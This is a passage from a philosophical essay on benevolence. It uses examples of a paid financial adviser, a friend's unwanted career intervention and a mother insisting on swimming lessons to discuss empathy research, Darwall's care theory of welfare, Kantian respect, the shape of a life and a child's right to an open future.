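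In the first of three studies, 90 students each imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close family member had just been evicted. They chose how much help to offer from seven options, starting with no help and then an apartment guide, with each later option requiring more of the helper. They also rated their sadness, distress and empathic concern. To measure oneness, the researchers asked them to pick one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to represent the relationship, and to rate how far they would use the word "we" to describe it. Across the three studies, empathic concern no longer predicted helping once the researchers controlled for oneness.

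Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, had doubted that merging ever really happens, "except perhaps in some mystical states". In *Is Empathy-Induced Helping Due to Self-Other Merging?* (1997), Batson and his colleagues reported two experiments. While hearing about a young woman in need, half the participants tried to stay objective and half imagined her feelings. The researchers measured merging in three ways, including the overlapping circles, and claimed to have avoided several faults in Cialdini's methods. This time, the effect of empathy on helping was clear. Cialdini's side disagreed in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?* (1997), presenting new data and reanalyses in support of oneness and concluding that empathy by itself leads at best to superficial help.

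It is doubtful that oneness, as Cialdini measured it, is a selfish motive. A woman of 30 who saves for herself at 70 is looking after herself because she and the older woman are the same person. Helping a friend would be selfish in this way only if the helper believed that she and the friend were also the same person, and choosing a pair of overlapping circles is no evidence that she believes this. May (2011) examined the objection in *Egoism, Empathy, and Self-Other Merging*, and the Stanford entry reports his view that anyone who really believed he existed in two separate bodies would be delusional.

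Cialdini and his colleagues would agree, because they say that the merging is conceptual and that nobody confuses the two bodies. In that case, someone who offers a friend a bed for the week knows which of them has lost a home. Perhaps she cares only because she sees something of herself in the friend. That would explain where her concern came from, but the concern could still be for the friend. The adviser is different, because he would be content to see Clara ruined if he could keep the fee.

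Cialdini's second argument, from evolution, is open to a similar reply. Friendship, kinship and similarity may be signs of shared genes, and natural selection may have led people to help those who share theirs. Sober and Wilson point out that this does not settle whether people's ultimate desires are altruistic. A mother whose ultimate desire is for her child to thrive is psychologically an altruist, even if she has that desire because it helped her ancestors leave descendants.

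Psychologists are now more confident that empathy leads to helping than about why it does. Most of the early studies were small, but McAuliffe and his colleagues found clear support for the link in a preregistered 2018 online study of 680 people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that Batson has made several popular egoistic explanations much less plausible without proving that altruism exists. Some of the students who thought no other person would know of their choice may have believed that God would know. Others may ultimately have wanted to obey a moral principle or a social norm, which would make them more like Kant's second shopkeeper than a friend.

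### Paid people who also care

A nurse may take a job for the wage and still want her patients to recover for their own sakes. In the formula above, both *a* and *b* are positive. Her concern is genuine as long as the patients' good is one of her ultimate aims, and the definition doesn't require it to be the only one. On Kim's reading, Aristotle rejects the idea that we should do good to a friend only for the friend's sake. Kim compares this with marriage, since few people say when they propose that their own happiness is irrelevant.

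The counterfactual test gives a misleading answer if we apply it to the nurse's whole job. She would stop coming if the hospital stopped paying, because she has rent to pay, but a nurse who loved her patients might stop too. Choices that don't affect her pay are more revealing, such as whether she sits for ten minutes with a frightened man after her shift. A private tutor who tells a pupil that he no longer needs lessons gives even better evidence, because she loses money by doing so.

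Motives can also change over a career. Batson usually aroused empathy by asking people to imagine how someone felt, and the adviser has to do this for forty years to be any good at his work. It would be surprising if he never came to care about Clara at all. The philosophers Piccinini and Schulz, whose view the Stanford entry describes, allow that a desire for another person's welfare can be ultimate even if it was acquired through rewards. They call this "non-classical" altruism. By the time Clara is 60, the adviser may want her to flourish whether or not he profits, although he began by wanting only his fee. If so, a lasting model of her good would have helped to produce his concern for her.

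Payment can also weaken the motive to help. In a 2008 study, Warneken and Tomasello found some evidence that rewarding 20-month-olds for helping made them less inclined to help later without a reward. After years of sending Clara invoices, an adviser who once liked her might think about her only when one is due. We can't tell from the payment alone which effect it has had.

### What Clara has reason to want

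While the contract lasts and the measure is accurate, the adviser who wants only money serves Clara as well as anyone could. His help becomes unreliable when either condition fails. Suppose his fee depends on her income, because income is easier to measure than how well her life is going. He knows a job with lower pay would suit her better, but he steers her away from it. His model of her good is still accurate, but he has no reason to act on it when it conflicts with his fee. This matters to the success reading because, even if reliable help requires a stable model, the model doesn't make help reliable unless the benefactor also has a lasting motive to promote the other person's good.

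Sober and Wilson made a similar point in their evolutionary argument for altruism. A parent who looks after a child only for her own pleasure will stop if the care stops being pleasant. A parent who wants the child's welfare for its own sake depends on one fewer link that could break, and a parent with both motives still has one if the other fails. Stich, Doris and Roedder (2010) find the evolutionary arguments on both sides unconvincing, and natural selection might well have made the link between a child's distress and a parent's own very hard to break, though a contract is much easier to break.

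Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the adviser's incentive to help Clara will lapse permanently. The chance that it lasts forty years is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. If he also cares about her, and his concern has the same yearly chance of lapsing, independently of the incentive, the chance that at least one motive lasts forty years is about 69 per cent. These figures are invented, and the two motives are not independent if pay weakens concern. But the example shows why Clara might want an adviser who cares about her even if she wants only good advice.

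Whether she lacks anything while the advice stays good depends on what well-being is. A hedonist would say she loses nothing if she never discovers his motives, since her experiences are the same either way. On a desire theory, she is worse off if she wants him to care about her, even if she still believes he does, though some desire theorists would question whether a desire about his motives is about her own life. Anyone who counts fellowship as good for people will say that his forty years of paid attention did not give her fellowship.

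Clara would not want this kind of concern from many of her benefactors. Most people are content with a dentist who is skilful and wants to be paid, and some would be alarmed by a dentist who loved them. Concern can also cover fewer of a person's problems than a good contract does. In a 1990 study by Dovidio, Allen and Schroeder, participants focused on one of two problems that a young woman faced, and those who felt empathy for her became more willing to help with that problem specifically. The adviser has to attend to all of Clara's problems, since any of them may cost him money. If she has friends who care about her, she can reasonably accept that he acts for gain. But if she has counted him as one of those friends for forty years, she has been mistaken about one of the main relationships in her life.

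## A friend whose help goes wrong

Tom and Nora have been friends since university. Nora designs bridges for an engineering firm. Tom knows the firm's director and persuades him to make her head of her department. Tom wants nothing for himself and expects her to be delighted. But the new job is all budgets and meetings, and within a month she is miserable.

Whether this counts against Tom's benevolence seems to depend on how he came to be wrong. Perhaps he could not have known, because Nora had told him for years that she wanted to run the department and changed her mind the week before without telling anyone. Perhaps he never asked, because he would have loved the post himself and assumed she would too. Or perhaps he asked, she told him she would rather go on designing bridges, and he went ahead anyway.

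Tom has a false model of Nora's good in every version. If he could not have known it was false, the model had been accurate for years and went out of date in a week. If he never asked, it was mostly a model of his own good. If he ignored her answer, he may have thought she was only being modest and so misread what she wanted. Or he may have believed her but thought she was wrong about what would be good for her, which makes his help paternalistic.

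### Care before knowledge

According to Darwall's rational care theory of welfare, what is good for Nora is what it would be rational to want for her insofar as one cares about her. So neither Tom's wishes for her nor her own wishes determine what is good for her. Barrett, by contrast, suggests that a person's welfare consists in what she actually desires for her own sake. If Barrett is right, Tom could learn nearly everything he needs by asking Nora what she wants for herself, whereas on Darwall's view he would still have to consider whether someone who cared about her should want it for her.

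*A Kantian Theory of Welfare?* (Hurka 2006) explains that standard theories start with the concept of welfare and define care as a desire for it. Darwall reverses this order of explanation and starts with care for the person. Hurka sees this as an extension of the Kantian idea that lying to people or killing them is wrong because persons themselves have a value that demands respect. On Darwall's theory, Nora's happiness in her work matters because Nora matters.

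Darwall argues, in part, that someone could want another person's good without caring about that person. Mill thought that people come to want money for itself because they associate it with the things it buys. A desire for Nora's good might arise by a similar association, or on a whim, and involve no concern for Nora. If she were miserable, someone with only this desire would be frustrated, as he might be when his team loses, whereas Tom, if he cares about her, would be sad for her.

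Darwall also argues from disagreement. Suppose a man enjoys believing that his novel has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two people who care about him might agree on all the non-normative facts, those that leave open what anyone ought to do or want, and still disagree about whether the illusion is good for him. Darwall thinks they can then be disagreeing only about whether someone who cares about him should want him to have the illusion.

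In the novelist's case, both people care, but at most one of them is right about the novelist's good. So Tom could have cared about Nora, known every non-normative fact about her and the job, and still been wrong about her good.

Darwall's theory is about which concept should define the other, and it leaves open which comes first in anyone's mind. But he also makes the psychological observation that we can explain why Tom wants Nora's good by saying that he cares about her, but never the other way around. If that is right, Tom's care comes first, and his ideas about what to want for her come later and may change while his care does not.

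### Is the theory circular?

Guillaume Dye, who reviewed Darwall's book for Metapsychology in 2005, raises a dilemma about whether the connection between caring about someone and wanting her good is necessary or contingent. If it is necessary, we seem to have to explain care in terms of a person's good, and then we can't use care to explain what her good is. If it is contingent, someone could care about Nora without wanting anything good for her, which is hard to make sense of.

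Darwall answers that we can identify care without defining it, just as people could talk about water long before they knew its chemistry. They could do so because the word picked out a natural substance in the rivers and lakes. He thinks psychological research on empathy and sympathy shows that care is also a natural kind. Dye considers this strategy hopeless because Darwall would have to find a psychological state that matches what we ordinarily call care and then describe it without mentioning the person's good. Still, Dye accepts that Darwall has identified a real connection between the concepts of care and a person's good.

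The dilemma is a serious problem for the definition of welfare but does little to support the constitutive reading. If caring about Nora necessarily includes wanting her good, Tom must think that some things are good for her, but he doesn't have to know which. If the connection between caring and wanting her good is only contingent, he needs even less.

Another objection adapts a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. According to the objection, Tom should want Nora to keep designing bridges because that is good for her, but Darwall seems committed to saying that it is good for her because those who care about her should want it. Darwall replies by comparing care with belief. Truth can guide what we ought to believe because the two are different concepts. Welfare could guide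 care in the same way only if it were similarly independent of what those who care about someone should want for her. He takes the novelist's case to show that it isn't, because people can agree on all the non-normative facts and still disagree about someone's welfare.

Some concepts seem both to guide an attitude and to be normative themselves, which this reply assumes is impossible. Goodness, for example, is a normative concept, and the fact that an outcome would be good is a reason to bring it about. So the natural order may be right after all, and caring about Nora may consist at least partly in wanting her to have what is good for her.

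Even then, Tom could want this before he knew what it was. A manager can want the best candidate to get a job before she has read any of the applications. Two descriptions of Tom are easy to confuse:

- Tom wants Nora to have whatever is good for her.
- There is something that is good for Nora, and Tom wants her to have it.

The friend can want her good and still choose something bad for her, as he does with the promotion. He wants the promotion for her because he wants her good and falsely believes the promotion would be good for her. If he would stop wanting it on learning the truth, then he wanted her good all along.

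### Whose idea of happiness?

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that we can benefit people only according to their own concept of happiness, not ours, and that forcing a gift on them doesn't benefit them. He makes exceptions for young children and people who are insane. He also says that we may refuse to help people get things that we don't think will make them happy, unless they have a right to those things.

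This gives Tom more freedom to hold back than to interfere. Kant would let him decline to help Nora get the post of department head if she longed for it and he thought it would ruin her, but would not let him arrange it for her if she dreaded it, even if he thought it would be very good for her. If Tom could not have known that she had changed her mind, he followed her concept of happiness as well as anyone could. If he never asked her, he followed his own, and that would be true even if she had turned out to like the job.

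Nora often knows best, but if that were the only reason to let her concept decide, the rule would no longer apply when a friend knew better. Herman (2007), writing on Kant's ethics, distinguishes valuing something, which may be little more than being in favour of it, from value, which is a standard of correctness. In these terms, Nora may value her life as a designer and be mistaken about its value, but Kant's rule applies whether or not she has proved that she is right.

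Darwall's distinction between care and respect offers a better explanation. Someone who cares about Nora gives weight to her preferences only so far as they bear on her welfare, while someone who respects her gives them weight because they are hers. Darwall says we may rightly think that a friend's unhealthy habits harm him and also think that respect gives us reason not to put undue pressure on him to change. He adds that, from the perspective of someone who cares about Nora, her faring well is good absolutely, not only good for her. In *Reply to Griffin, Raz, and Wolf* (2006), he answers his critics on whether welfare has this kind of force.

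So if Tom believed Nora's answer and overrode it, he may have cared about her a great deal, but he failed to respect her. Care should still have made him take her answer seriously as evidence. She has watched three heads of department do the job, so he needs a good reason to doubt her when she says she would hate it.

Kant also doubted that people have a settled concept of their own happiness. He says in the *Groundwork* that everyone wants to be happy, but nobody can say definitely and consistently what he really wants. If Kant is right, Tom could not get a stable model of Nora's happiness even from Nora. Tom could still follow Kant's rule on each occasion by asking her what she wants now.

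### What practical wisdom adds

Rosalind Hursthouse follows Aristotle in holding that full virtue needs practical wisdom as well as good intentions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on virtue ethics, she and Glen Pettigrove compare adults with well-meaning adolescents, who often harm the people they intend to benefit because they don't know how to help or have a limited and often mistaken idea of what is beneficial. We rarely blame small children for this ignorance, but adults are at fault when they are thoughtless or short-sighted, or when they assume that what suits them will suit everyone.

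If Tom never asked, he made this assumption. If he could not have known, his mistake is no evidence that he lacks practical wisdom, since even a wise friend acting on good evidence will sometimes be wrong. Hursthouse's view therefore fits the common reaction that the unwanted promotion reflects much worse on Tom in the first case than in the second.

This case is the best support so far for the virtue reading, but it supports requiring only a lasting ability. A practically wise person knows roughly what helps and hurts people, how much they differ, and when to ask. She may have no lasting model of any particular person. The emergency nurse who forgets her patients by the end of the month can have all the practical wisdom her work requires.

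A friendship is different because it gives people many chances to learn about each other. Tom has heard Nora talk about bridges for twenty years. If he still doesn't know that she loves designing them, he either hasn't been listening or can't draw an obvious conclusion, and both are failures of practical wisdom. So a person with the complete virtue of benevolence would normally have a detailed and fairly accurate model of an old friend's good, although the model is a result of the virtue and not a part of it.

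### Sharing a friend's ends

Frankfurt describes love as a disinterested concern for the good of the beloved. He contrasts it with charity in a passage that Bagley quotes in *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy*. Someone who is eager to help the sick or the poor will be content with any sick or poor person, but a lover can't accept a substitute. Bagley observes that love should also persist through an indefinite range of changes in the beloved's personality and appearance. He reports Niko Kolodny's example of someone who wakes up to find that his closest friend means nothing to him, although neither has changed and nothing has happened between them. Kolodny thinks this person's emotions have gone seriously wrong. As in Frankfurt's account of caring, though, it is the concern that has to be stable.

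In *Against Beneficence* (2008), Kyla Ebels-Duggan argues that aiming at another person's good is the wrong model for love between adults. She criticizes the view, which she finds in Frankfurt's work, that a lover is a kind of benefactor. Frankfurt treated parents' love for small children as an especially pure case of love. Aiming at a baby's good makes sense, because a baby has hardly any projects of its own. But if Tom takes the same attitude to Nora, he puts himself in charge of judging what is good for her. Ebels-Duggan thinks he should share Nora's ends instead, so that her choice to design bridges gives him a reason to help her do it, and that he should trust her judgment that it is worth doing.

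Suppose Nora had come to love running the department after a bad first month. If loving someone means aiming at their good, Tom's interference turned out well. But if it means sharing their ends, he still treated her badly, because by arranging the promotion he worked against something she was trying to do.

Velleman goes further and denies that love aims at any result. On his view, love is an attitude toward the person, modelled on respect. He says a lover who was merely a bundle of urges to care and share and please would be "an interfering, ingratiating nightmare". That is a reasonable complaint about someone who can't stop helping, but it is less clear why a person who loves Nora shouldn't want things to go well for her.

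In *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, Stern and Watts draw on the Danish thinkers Søren Kierkegaard and K. E. Løgstrup to defend the idea that love aims at the beloved's good. Løgstrup held that whenever we have anything to do with another person, we hold something of her life in our hands. It may be only a passing mood, or it may be whether her life flourishes. Tom has some power over Nora's career, whether or not he wants it, because the director listens to him, and he uses that power even if he says nothing. Løgstrup concluded that we must use such power in whatever way best serves the other person.

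This answers Velleman better than it answers Ebels-Duggan, who also expects Tom to use his power on Nora's behalf and disagrees only about how he should decide. Kierkegaard's protection against interference depends on his belief that care is ultimately concerned with a person's need for God. Løgstrup leaves God out, which brings back the danger of interference, because Tom could sincerely think that the promotion would serve Nora best. But Stern and Watts have another point against Velleman, since Kierkegaard and Løgstrup both hold that love attends to a particular individual. Someone who attended to Nora in this way would have noticed the bridges. The individual is easy to overlook if the object of love is the value that all human beings share.

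Sharing someone's ends is harder when those ends are doing him harm. Darwall's depressed man wants to stay at home alone, and a friend who shared that end would leave him there. Ebels-Duggan could reply that the man has other ends, such as keeping his friends, and that the friend should help him with those. But to decide which of his ends to take up, the friend has to judge what really matters to him, which brings her close to having a model of his good.

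People's ends also change because of their friends. Bagley describes Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett's view that friends characteristically shape each other's outlook, so that one might come to share the other's enthusiasm for ballet. If Nora takes up ballet because Tom loves it, he could not have known beforehand that it would be one of her ends, since the friendship produced it. If Tom had completed his account of Nora's good in their first year, it would have left out whatever the friendship later added.

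To share Nora's ends, Tom therefore still has to know things about her, and her ends may change as quickly as her good does. But her ends are easier to discover than her good, because she can usually tell him what she is trying to do. This account is also about love, and it would demand too much of benevolence in general, since people can wish a stranger well without adopting his projects.

### Why someone who cares would ask

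The best argument that concern for someone requires knowledge of her good starts with a principle about means and ends. Anyone who aims at an end ought either to take the necessary means in his power or to give up the end. Darwall thinks that anyone who cares about another person is similarly required to be guided by that person's good.

1. If Tom cares about Nora, he ought to be guided by her good.
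2. He can't be guided by her good if he has no idea what it is.
3. He can usually find out a lot about it at little cost, for example by asking her.
4. So if he cares about her, he has reason to find out.
5. If he goes on making no effort to find out, and nothing prevents him, that is evidence that he doesn't care about her.

Darwall thinks Tom's reasons to be guided by Nora's good depend on her being worth caring about, which Tom accepts in caring about her. Darwall doesn't think Tom's caring creates these reasons, because they would then vanish as soon as Tom stopped caring. Requirements that come from an ordinary end do vanish when a person gives up the end. A man who stops wanting to learn the piano, for example, no longer needs lessons.

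The step from 4 to 5 is the weakest. People neglect things they have reason to do. For example, a man who never sees a doctor may badly want to live. A friend may also fail to ask because he thinks he already knows the answer.

A small calculation shows how hard it can be to tell a confident friend from an indifferent one. Let *a* be the weight that Tom gives to Nora's good for its own sake, *p* the probability, by his own estimate, that the promotion would suit her, *L* how much she would lose if it didn't, and *c* the cost to him of asking. Suppose that she would answer truthfully and correctly, and that he would drop the plan if she said no. Then asking is worth the cost to him if

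*a*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

Let *L* be 100 and *c* be 1. If Tom gives Nora's good a weight of 1 and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance he is wrong, the left side comes to 10, and he asks. If he gives her good a weight of only 0.05 and still thinks there is a 10 per cent chance he is wrong, it comes to 0.5, and he doesn't ask. It also comes to 0.5 if he gives her good full weight but thinks there is only a 0.5 per cent chance he is wrong. In both of these cases, Nora sees only that he didn't ask.

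They are easier to tell apart when the failure persists. Suppose that before the promotion Tom had thrown Nora a surprise party she hated and booked her a holiday she spent wishing she were at home. A friend who noticed this would be less sure of himself by now, and if he cared about her he would start asking. If Tom is still certain, how Nora fares has had no effect on what he believes is good for her. This looks like the insensitivity to evidence that makes us hesitate to call a state of mind a belief.

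Even so, a devoted person can be stubborn. A father may be miserable when he finds that he has made his daughter unhappy, and then do much the same thing the following year. His distress is evidence of concern, and it has to be weighed against his refusal to learn. There are also good reasons for not asking. A question can spoil a present or upset someone who is grieving, and Nora might find it tiresome if a friend were always checking what was good for her. So persistent indifference to finding out what is good for someone is evidence against concern, and sometimes strong evidence, but it isn't conclusive.

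### A model, or a readiness to form one?

The argument gives Tom a reason to find out what is good for Nora, even before he has found out anything. When they met at university, he knew almost nothing about her. He could have begun to care about her that week, which would have given him a reason to get to know her. If care required a model of what was good for her in particular, he would have had to get to know her first, for some other reason.

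A defender of the constitutive reading might answer that readiness to learn doesn't count for much if it never produces any knowledge. This is fair in a long friendship, where a friend who was ready to learn would have learned something by now. But circumstances can prevent people from learning. Suppose a woman's brother has been in a foreign prison for ten years, with no visits and no letters. She remembers him at nineteen and doesn't know whether he is ill or what he now hopes for, though she badly wants to find out. Her model of his good is ten years old and probably wrong, but nobody would conclude that she doesn't care about him.

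Tom can also have a model of Nora without being ready to correct it. He may have had the same model for twenty years and ignore everything that conflicts with it. Having a fixed model like that doesn't show that he cares about her.

The constitutive reading is therefore less plausible than the weaker claim that being benevolent toward a person requires being ready to respond to evidence about that person's good. This readiness needs to last only as long as the benevolence does. The onlooker at the well has it if she would stop running if she saw that the well was covered, even if she never thinks about the child again. A friend's readiness has to last much longer because a friend's concern does.

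The clearest test of Tom's readiness comes when Nora tells him she is miserable. He might be appalled and ask what she would like him to do. She may want him to talk to the director or to leave things alone. Or he might tell her she will get used to it. He could be right, since people do get used to new jobs, but he has no better grounds for thinking so than he had for arranging the promotion.

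## A parent raising a child

Ines is seven and hates her swimming lessons. Every Saturday she cries and asks to stay at home, and her mother, Ruth, takes her anyway. Tom failed to respect Nora if he overrode what she told him about her career. Few people would say that Ruth fails to respect Ines, and Kant's rule about following people's own concept of happiness doesn't cover young children. But Ruth still needs a reason to think the lessons are good for Ines, and it has to lie in the future, because for now they only make her unhappy.

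In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, an essay on machines as caregivers, Christian (2025) asks what could justify a parent in saying no to a child. The parent's own wishes may override the child's, as when she won't let him push a piece of metal into an electrical socket. She may be acting for the person he will become, who might be grateful that she limited his sweets. His goals may conflict, so that she has to serve the higher ones, or she may have a more objective idea of what is good for him. The parent's wishes alone would not make overruling the child benevolent, since a mother might insist on swimming lessons because she wanted a champion in the family. Any of the other three reasons could apply to Ruth.

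At the socket, a parent has to look only a second or two ahead, while Ruth is thinking of a boat that might capsize when Ines is thirty. But a person can be benevolent toward a child without taking a long view of the child's life. A babysitter who has Ines for one evening can be fond of her and want her to be happy without having any view about her at thirty. The long view seems to come with Ruth's responsibility for those years.

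The babysitter can't ignore the future entirely, though. Suppose she lets Ines watch a horror film that she knows will give her nightmares for a month, and doesn't mind because someone else will be looking after Ines by then. We would doubt that she cared about Ines, since Ines is the one who will have the nightmares. So benevolence toward someone with a future rules out indifference to known future harms, even if it doesn't require a plan for that person's life.

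### Hints for an anagram

A parent who feels sorry for a crying child might give in. Sibicky, Schroeder and Dovidio (1995), in *Empathy and Helping*, tested whether people who feel empathy give more thought to the later effects of their help. Their 84 participants encountered a person in distress who asked for hints to complete an anagram task. The researchers told some participants to imagine the person's feelings and others just to observe. They also warned half that too many hints could harm the person in the long term, and told the other half nothing about later effects.

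Participants who only observed gave about as many hints with the warning as without it. Those who imagined the person's feelings gave fewer hints when they had heard the warning. The researchers had predicted this from Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis. If these participants had only wanted to stop seeing someone struggle, they could have given more hints. An egoist can still say that these participants wanted to avoid feeling guilty later.

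Both groups that heard the warning knew the same thing about the person's good, but only the participants who had imagined the person's feelings acted on it. Like Clara's adviser when his fee depends on her income, the observers were not motivated enough by what they knew to act on it. The experiment also shows that giving less help can be a sign of more concern. The British Psychological Society's *The psychology of altruism* cites the experiment for the general point that altruism alone won't motivate people to give help that seems counter-productive.

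The study was small and concerned a minor favour, however, and the researchers supplied the warning themselves, so it doesn't show whether empathy makes people look for later harms that nobody has mentioned, as parents constantly have to. Batson's article for the National Humanities Center gives some reason to expect that it might. He describes human parental care as far more flexible and future-oriented than that of most other mammals, and suggests that it may be the prototype for empathy toward strangers.

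### Two lives with the same total

Ruth has to weigh miserable Saturdays now against benefits later. The simplest method is to add up how well Ines fares at each time, her momentary well-being, and treat the sum as her lifetime well-being. Suppose we could measure this on a scale from 0 to 10 for each of four twenty-year stages, and that Ines might have either of these lives:

| | Age 0–20 | 20–40 | 40–60 | 60–80 | Sum |
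|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising life | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Falling life | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

By this method, the lives are equally good. If the falling life ended at 3 instead of 2, it would be better. Many people still think the rising life is better.

In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), Velleman uses a similar pair of lives to argue that well-being does not add up in this way. One life goes from a deprived childhood to success and a peaceful retirement, the other from a blissful childhood to misery in old age. He needs only the premise that it is reasonable to think the first life is better, because anyone who simply adds up the moments has to dismiss that idea from the start.

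An opponent may suspect that people who prefer the rising life haven't accepted the numbers. Perhaps these people assume that adults feel joy and misery more intensely than children do, so that an 8 at seventy is worth more than an 8 at seven. Velleman doubts this. He thinks that if we asked them why they prefer the rising life, they would say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse, other things being equal.

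He also points out an odd consequence of adding, which is that a person would keep the points from a happy childhood whatever happened later. At twenty, someone with the falling life would already have 8 points, and her total could end up anywhere from 8 to 38. Someone with the rising life would have 2, and could never get above 32. But readers of a biography don't think, after the early chapters, that the subject is already "fifteen years to the good".

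Velleman's explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. He imagines asking a politician who knows nothing about his own life whether he would like ten years of success in his thirties or in his fifties, and suspects he would have no preference. But the politician would care whether success came as the reward for a long struggle or as the prelude to a collapse. If he won the lottery instead of the election, he might be just as well off from day to day, but his years of struggle would have led to nothing. So two people's lives could both score 2, 4, 6 and 8 without being equally good, and we couldn't tell which was better from those numbers alone.

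On this view, Ines has an interest in having a good life and a separate interest in faring well at each moment, and neither automatically overrides the other. Later success can compensate for an unhappy youth, but Velleman denies that it makes those years any happier. That should worry parents who treat childhood mainly as training. Even if Ines benefits from Ruth's lessons when she is thirty, she will still have been miserable at the pool on Saturdays when she was seven.

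Velleman thinks a cow has only momentary interests. He assumes that a cow can't conceive of itself as lasting through time, and argues that if so, no sequence of moments can be better for it than another. A farmer who wanted his cows to fare well at each moment would then not need to consider their lives as a whole. A newborn baby has no idea of its future either, but Velleman requires only the bare capacity to care about something under some conditions, and a baby gains the capacity to care about its life by growing up. So Ruth could presumably act for the sake of Ines's whole life on the day Ines was born.

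### Does the shape matter?

Other philosophers prefer the rising life for different reasons. Michael Slote suggests that goods count for more when they come later. If we weight the four stages by 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, for example, the rising life comes to 24 and the falling life to 22. Velleman objects that a happy enough childhood could then make up for any decline. With these weights, raising the first stage of the falling life from 8 to 10 would make the two lives equal. Joshua Glasgow holds that it is bad in itself to become worse off than one used to be. Fletcher argues that well-being contributes more at the end of a life than at any other point.

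Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, tests Slote's and Glasgow's explanations with the example of a weekend. A man has a great time watching football with a friend on Friday but drinks too much, so he feels terrible on Saturday and only slightly better on Sunday. In another version, he drinks too much on Thursday, feels terrible on Friday and watches the football on Sunday. Dorsey doesn't think either weekend is preferable, even though the first gets worse and the second gets better. Glasgow accepts that the improving weekend is better, which seems to count heavily against his theory. Dorsey sides with Velleman and treats a rising shape as a sign of something else valuable, such as success in a long-term project.

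Some critics think the shape of a life has no value in itself. Fred Feldman points out that people whose fortunes have declined tend to be unhappy about it. That can't make one of the two lives in the table better than the other, because the numbers already include any such unhappiness. Dorsey makes a similar point by comparing O. J. Simpson with a fictional woman whose life runs the other way, from prison to fame as a basketball coach. He thinks her life has something good that Simpson's lacks, even if Simpson never minded his fall. In *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, Hersch and Weltman (2025) argue that people who judge rising lives better may be responding to other features that often come with an upward slope. On their view, as on Dorsey's, a parent would do better to promote those features than to aim at an upward slope.

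Others defend judging a whole life by adding the good and subtracting the bad. Another chapter called *Well-Being and Time* takes this view and holds that the story of a life matters only when it affects the person's experience. *A new well-being atomism* (2022) also holds that a life's value depends only on the value of its moments. Dorsey thinks we can accept that a life's shape matters and still judge the life by adding. Brown replies in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life* that this combination requires stronger commitments than Dorsey recognises, and that they are hard to defend.

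A parent who thought only about how Ines was faring now would go wrong on all of these views, because she would let Ines skip every lesson. The views disagree about a more careful parent, who estimates how well Ines will fare at each stage and adds up the results:

| If the rising life is better because... | ...a parent who adds up the stages misses |
|---|---|
| later goods count for more (Slote) | the age at which each good comes |
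| losing well-being is bad in itself (Glasgow) | whether each stage is better or worse than the one before |
| the end counts for more (Fletcher) | the extra weight of the last years |
| its struggles lead to success (Velleman) | the connections between events |
| it tends to have other good features (Hersch and Weltman) | those features, unless her estimates already include them |

If the rising life isn't better, she misses nothing on that count, but she might still miss what Ines could have become. Michal Masny has proposed that the goodness of a life depends on realising one's potential as well as on what actually happens. In a reply, *Not Living My Best Life*, Fletcher (2024) notes that this theory, if true, would have significant implications for duties of beneficence.

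These disagreements hardly matter for the swimming lessons, since all the theories agree that learning to swim is worth a few tears. They disagree in closer cases. Suppose that Ines is now twelve, has trained hard for five years, and wants to give up swimming for a theatre group she would enjoy just as much. A parent who only adds up how good each moment is for her has no reason to prefer either. Velleman's view gives some weight to the five years of training, because they would lead to something if Ines continued. But his examples are of people whose own efforts succeed or fail, so if it was Ruth who wanted the medals, winning one might add more to the story of Ruth's life than to her daughter's.

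### Keeping a child's options open

Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future". Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014) sets out the argument before criticising it. Adults have rights to choose their own religion, work and partners. Children can't exercise these rights yet, but other people can violate them in advance. Feinberg's example is a two-month-old baby who can't yet walk down the pavement, but would permanently lose the right to do so if someone cut off his legs. Feinberg calls such rights "rights-in-trust". *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that, in this metaphor, the trustee protects the rights partly against the children themselves. Feinberg wrote about *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a court case over whether Amish families should be exempt from compulsory schooling, and held that education should send children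 into adult life "with as many open opportunities as possible".

This seems to let a parent act for her child's good without knowing what that good will be. Ruth doesn't know whether Ines will want to be a diver or an accountant, but she can teach her to swim and to count. Ruth's model of Ines's good would then be mostly about means, and could stay much the same for years.

Millum argues that Feinberg can't provide this. If we derive children's rights from everything adults are free to choose, parents must keep open every option they can, which demands too much. In his example, Shamina takes a good job in another city, where her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons and teaches one fewer foreign language. She has closed off some of his options, but it is hard to believe she has violated his rights. The baby's case doesn't support such a broad right either. Cutting off the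 baby's legs would violate his present right not to be injured, and would take away the capacity to walk, which is much worse than losing access to some particular walks.

Feinberg might also appeal to the autonomy of the adult the child will become. Millum replies that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, she may take it, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. A child who isn't yet autonomous has made no such decision for a parent to respect.

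A more modest right, to a reasonable range of options, is easier to accept, and Millum finds it plausible. But deciding which options belong in the range requires knowing which are worth having. Ruth faces this difficulty in practice, since going to the pool on a Saturday means missing the theatre group. Whatever she does will close off something, so she has to make at least a provisional judgment about what is good for Ines.

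In *No right to an open future*, Millum adds that where the claims people make in the name of this right are justified, the child's interests or other uncontroversial rights are enough to support them. A simple calculation shows how her interests could do so. Suppose Ruth thinks Ines has a talent for music and could send her to a specialist school. If Ruth is right, Ines's later life will be worth 10, and if she is wrong, it will be worth 2. An ordinary school would give Ines a life worth 8 either way. If *p* is the probability that Ruth is right, the specialist school is better for Ines when

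10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 8,

that is, when *p* is above 0.75. The figures are invented, but they suggest why a parent should be slow to settle a young child's future. Ruth can hardly be 75 per cent sure when Ines is four. She might be by the time Ines is fourteen, and then keeping every option open could do Ines more harm than good.

### Revising the model as the child grows

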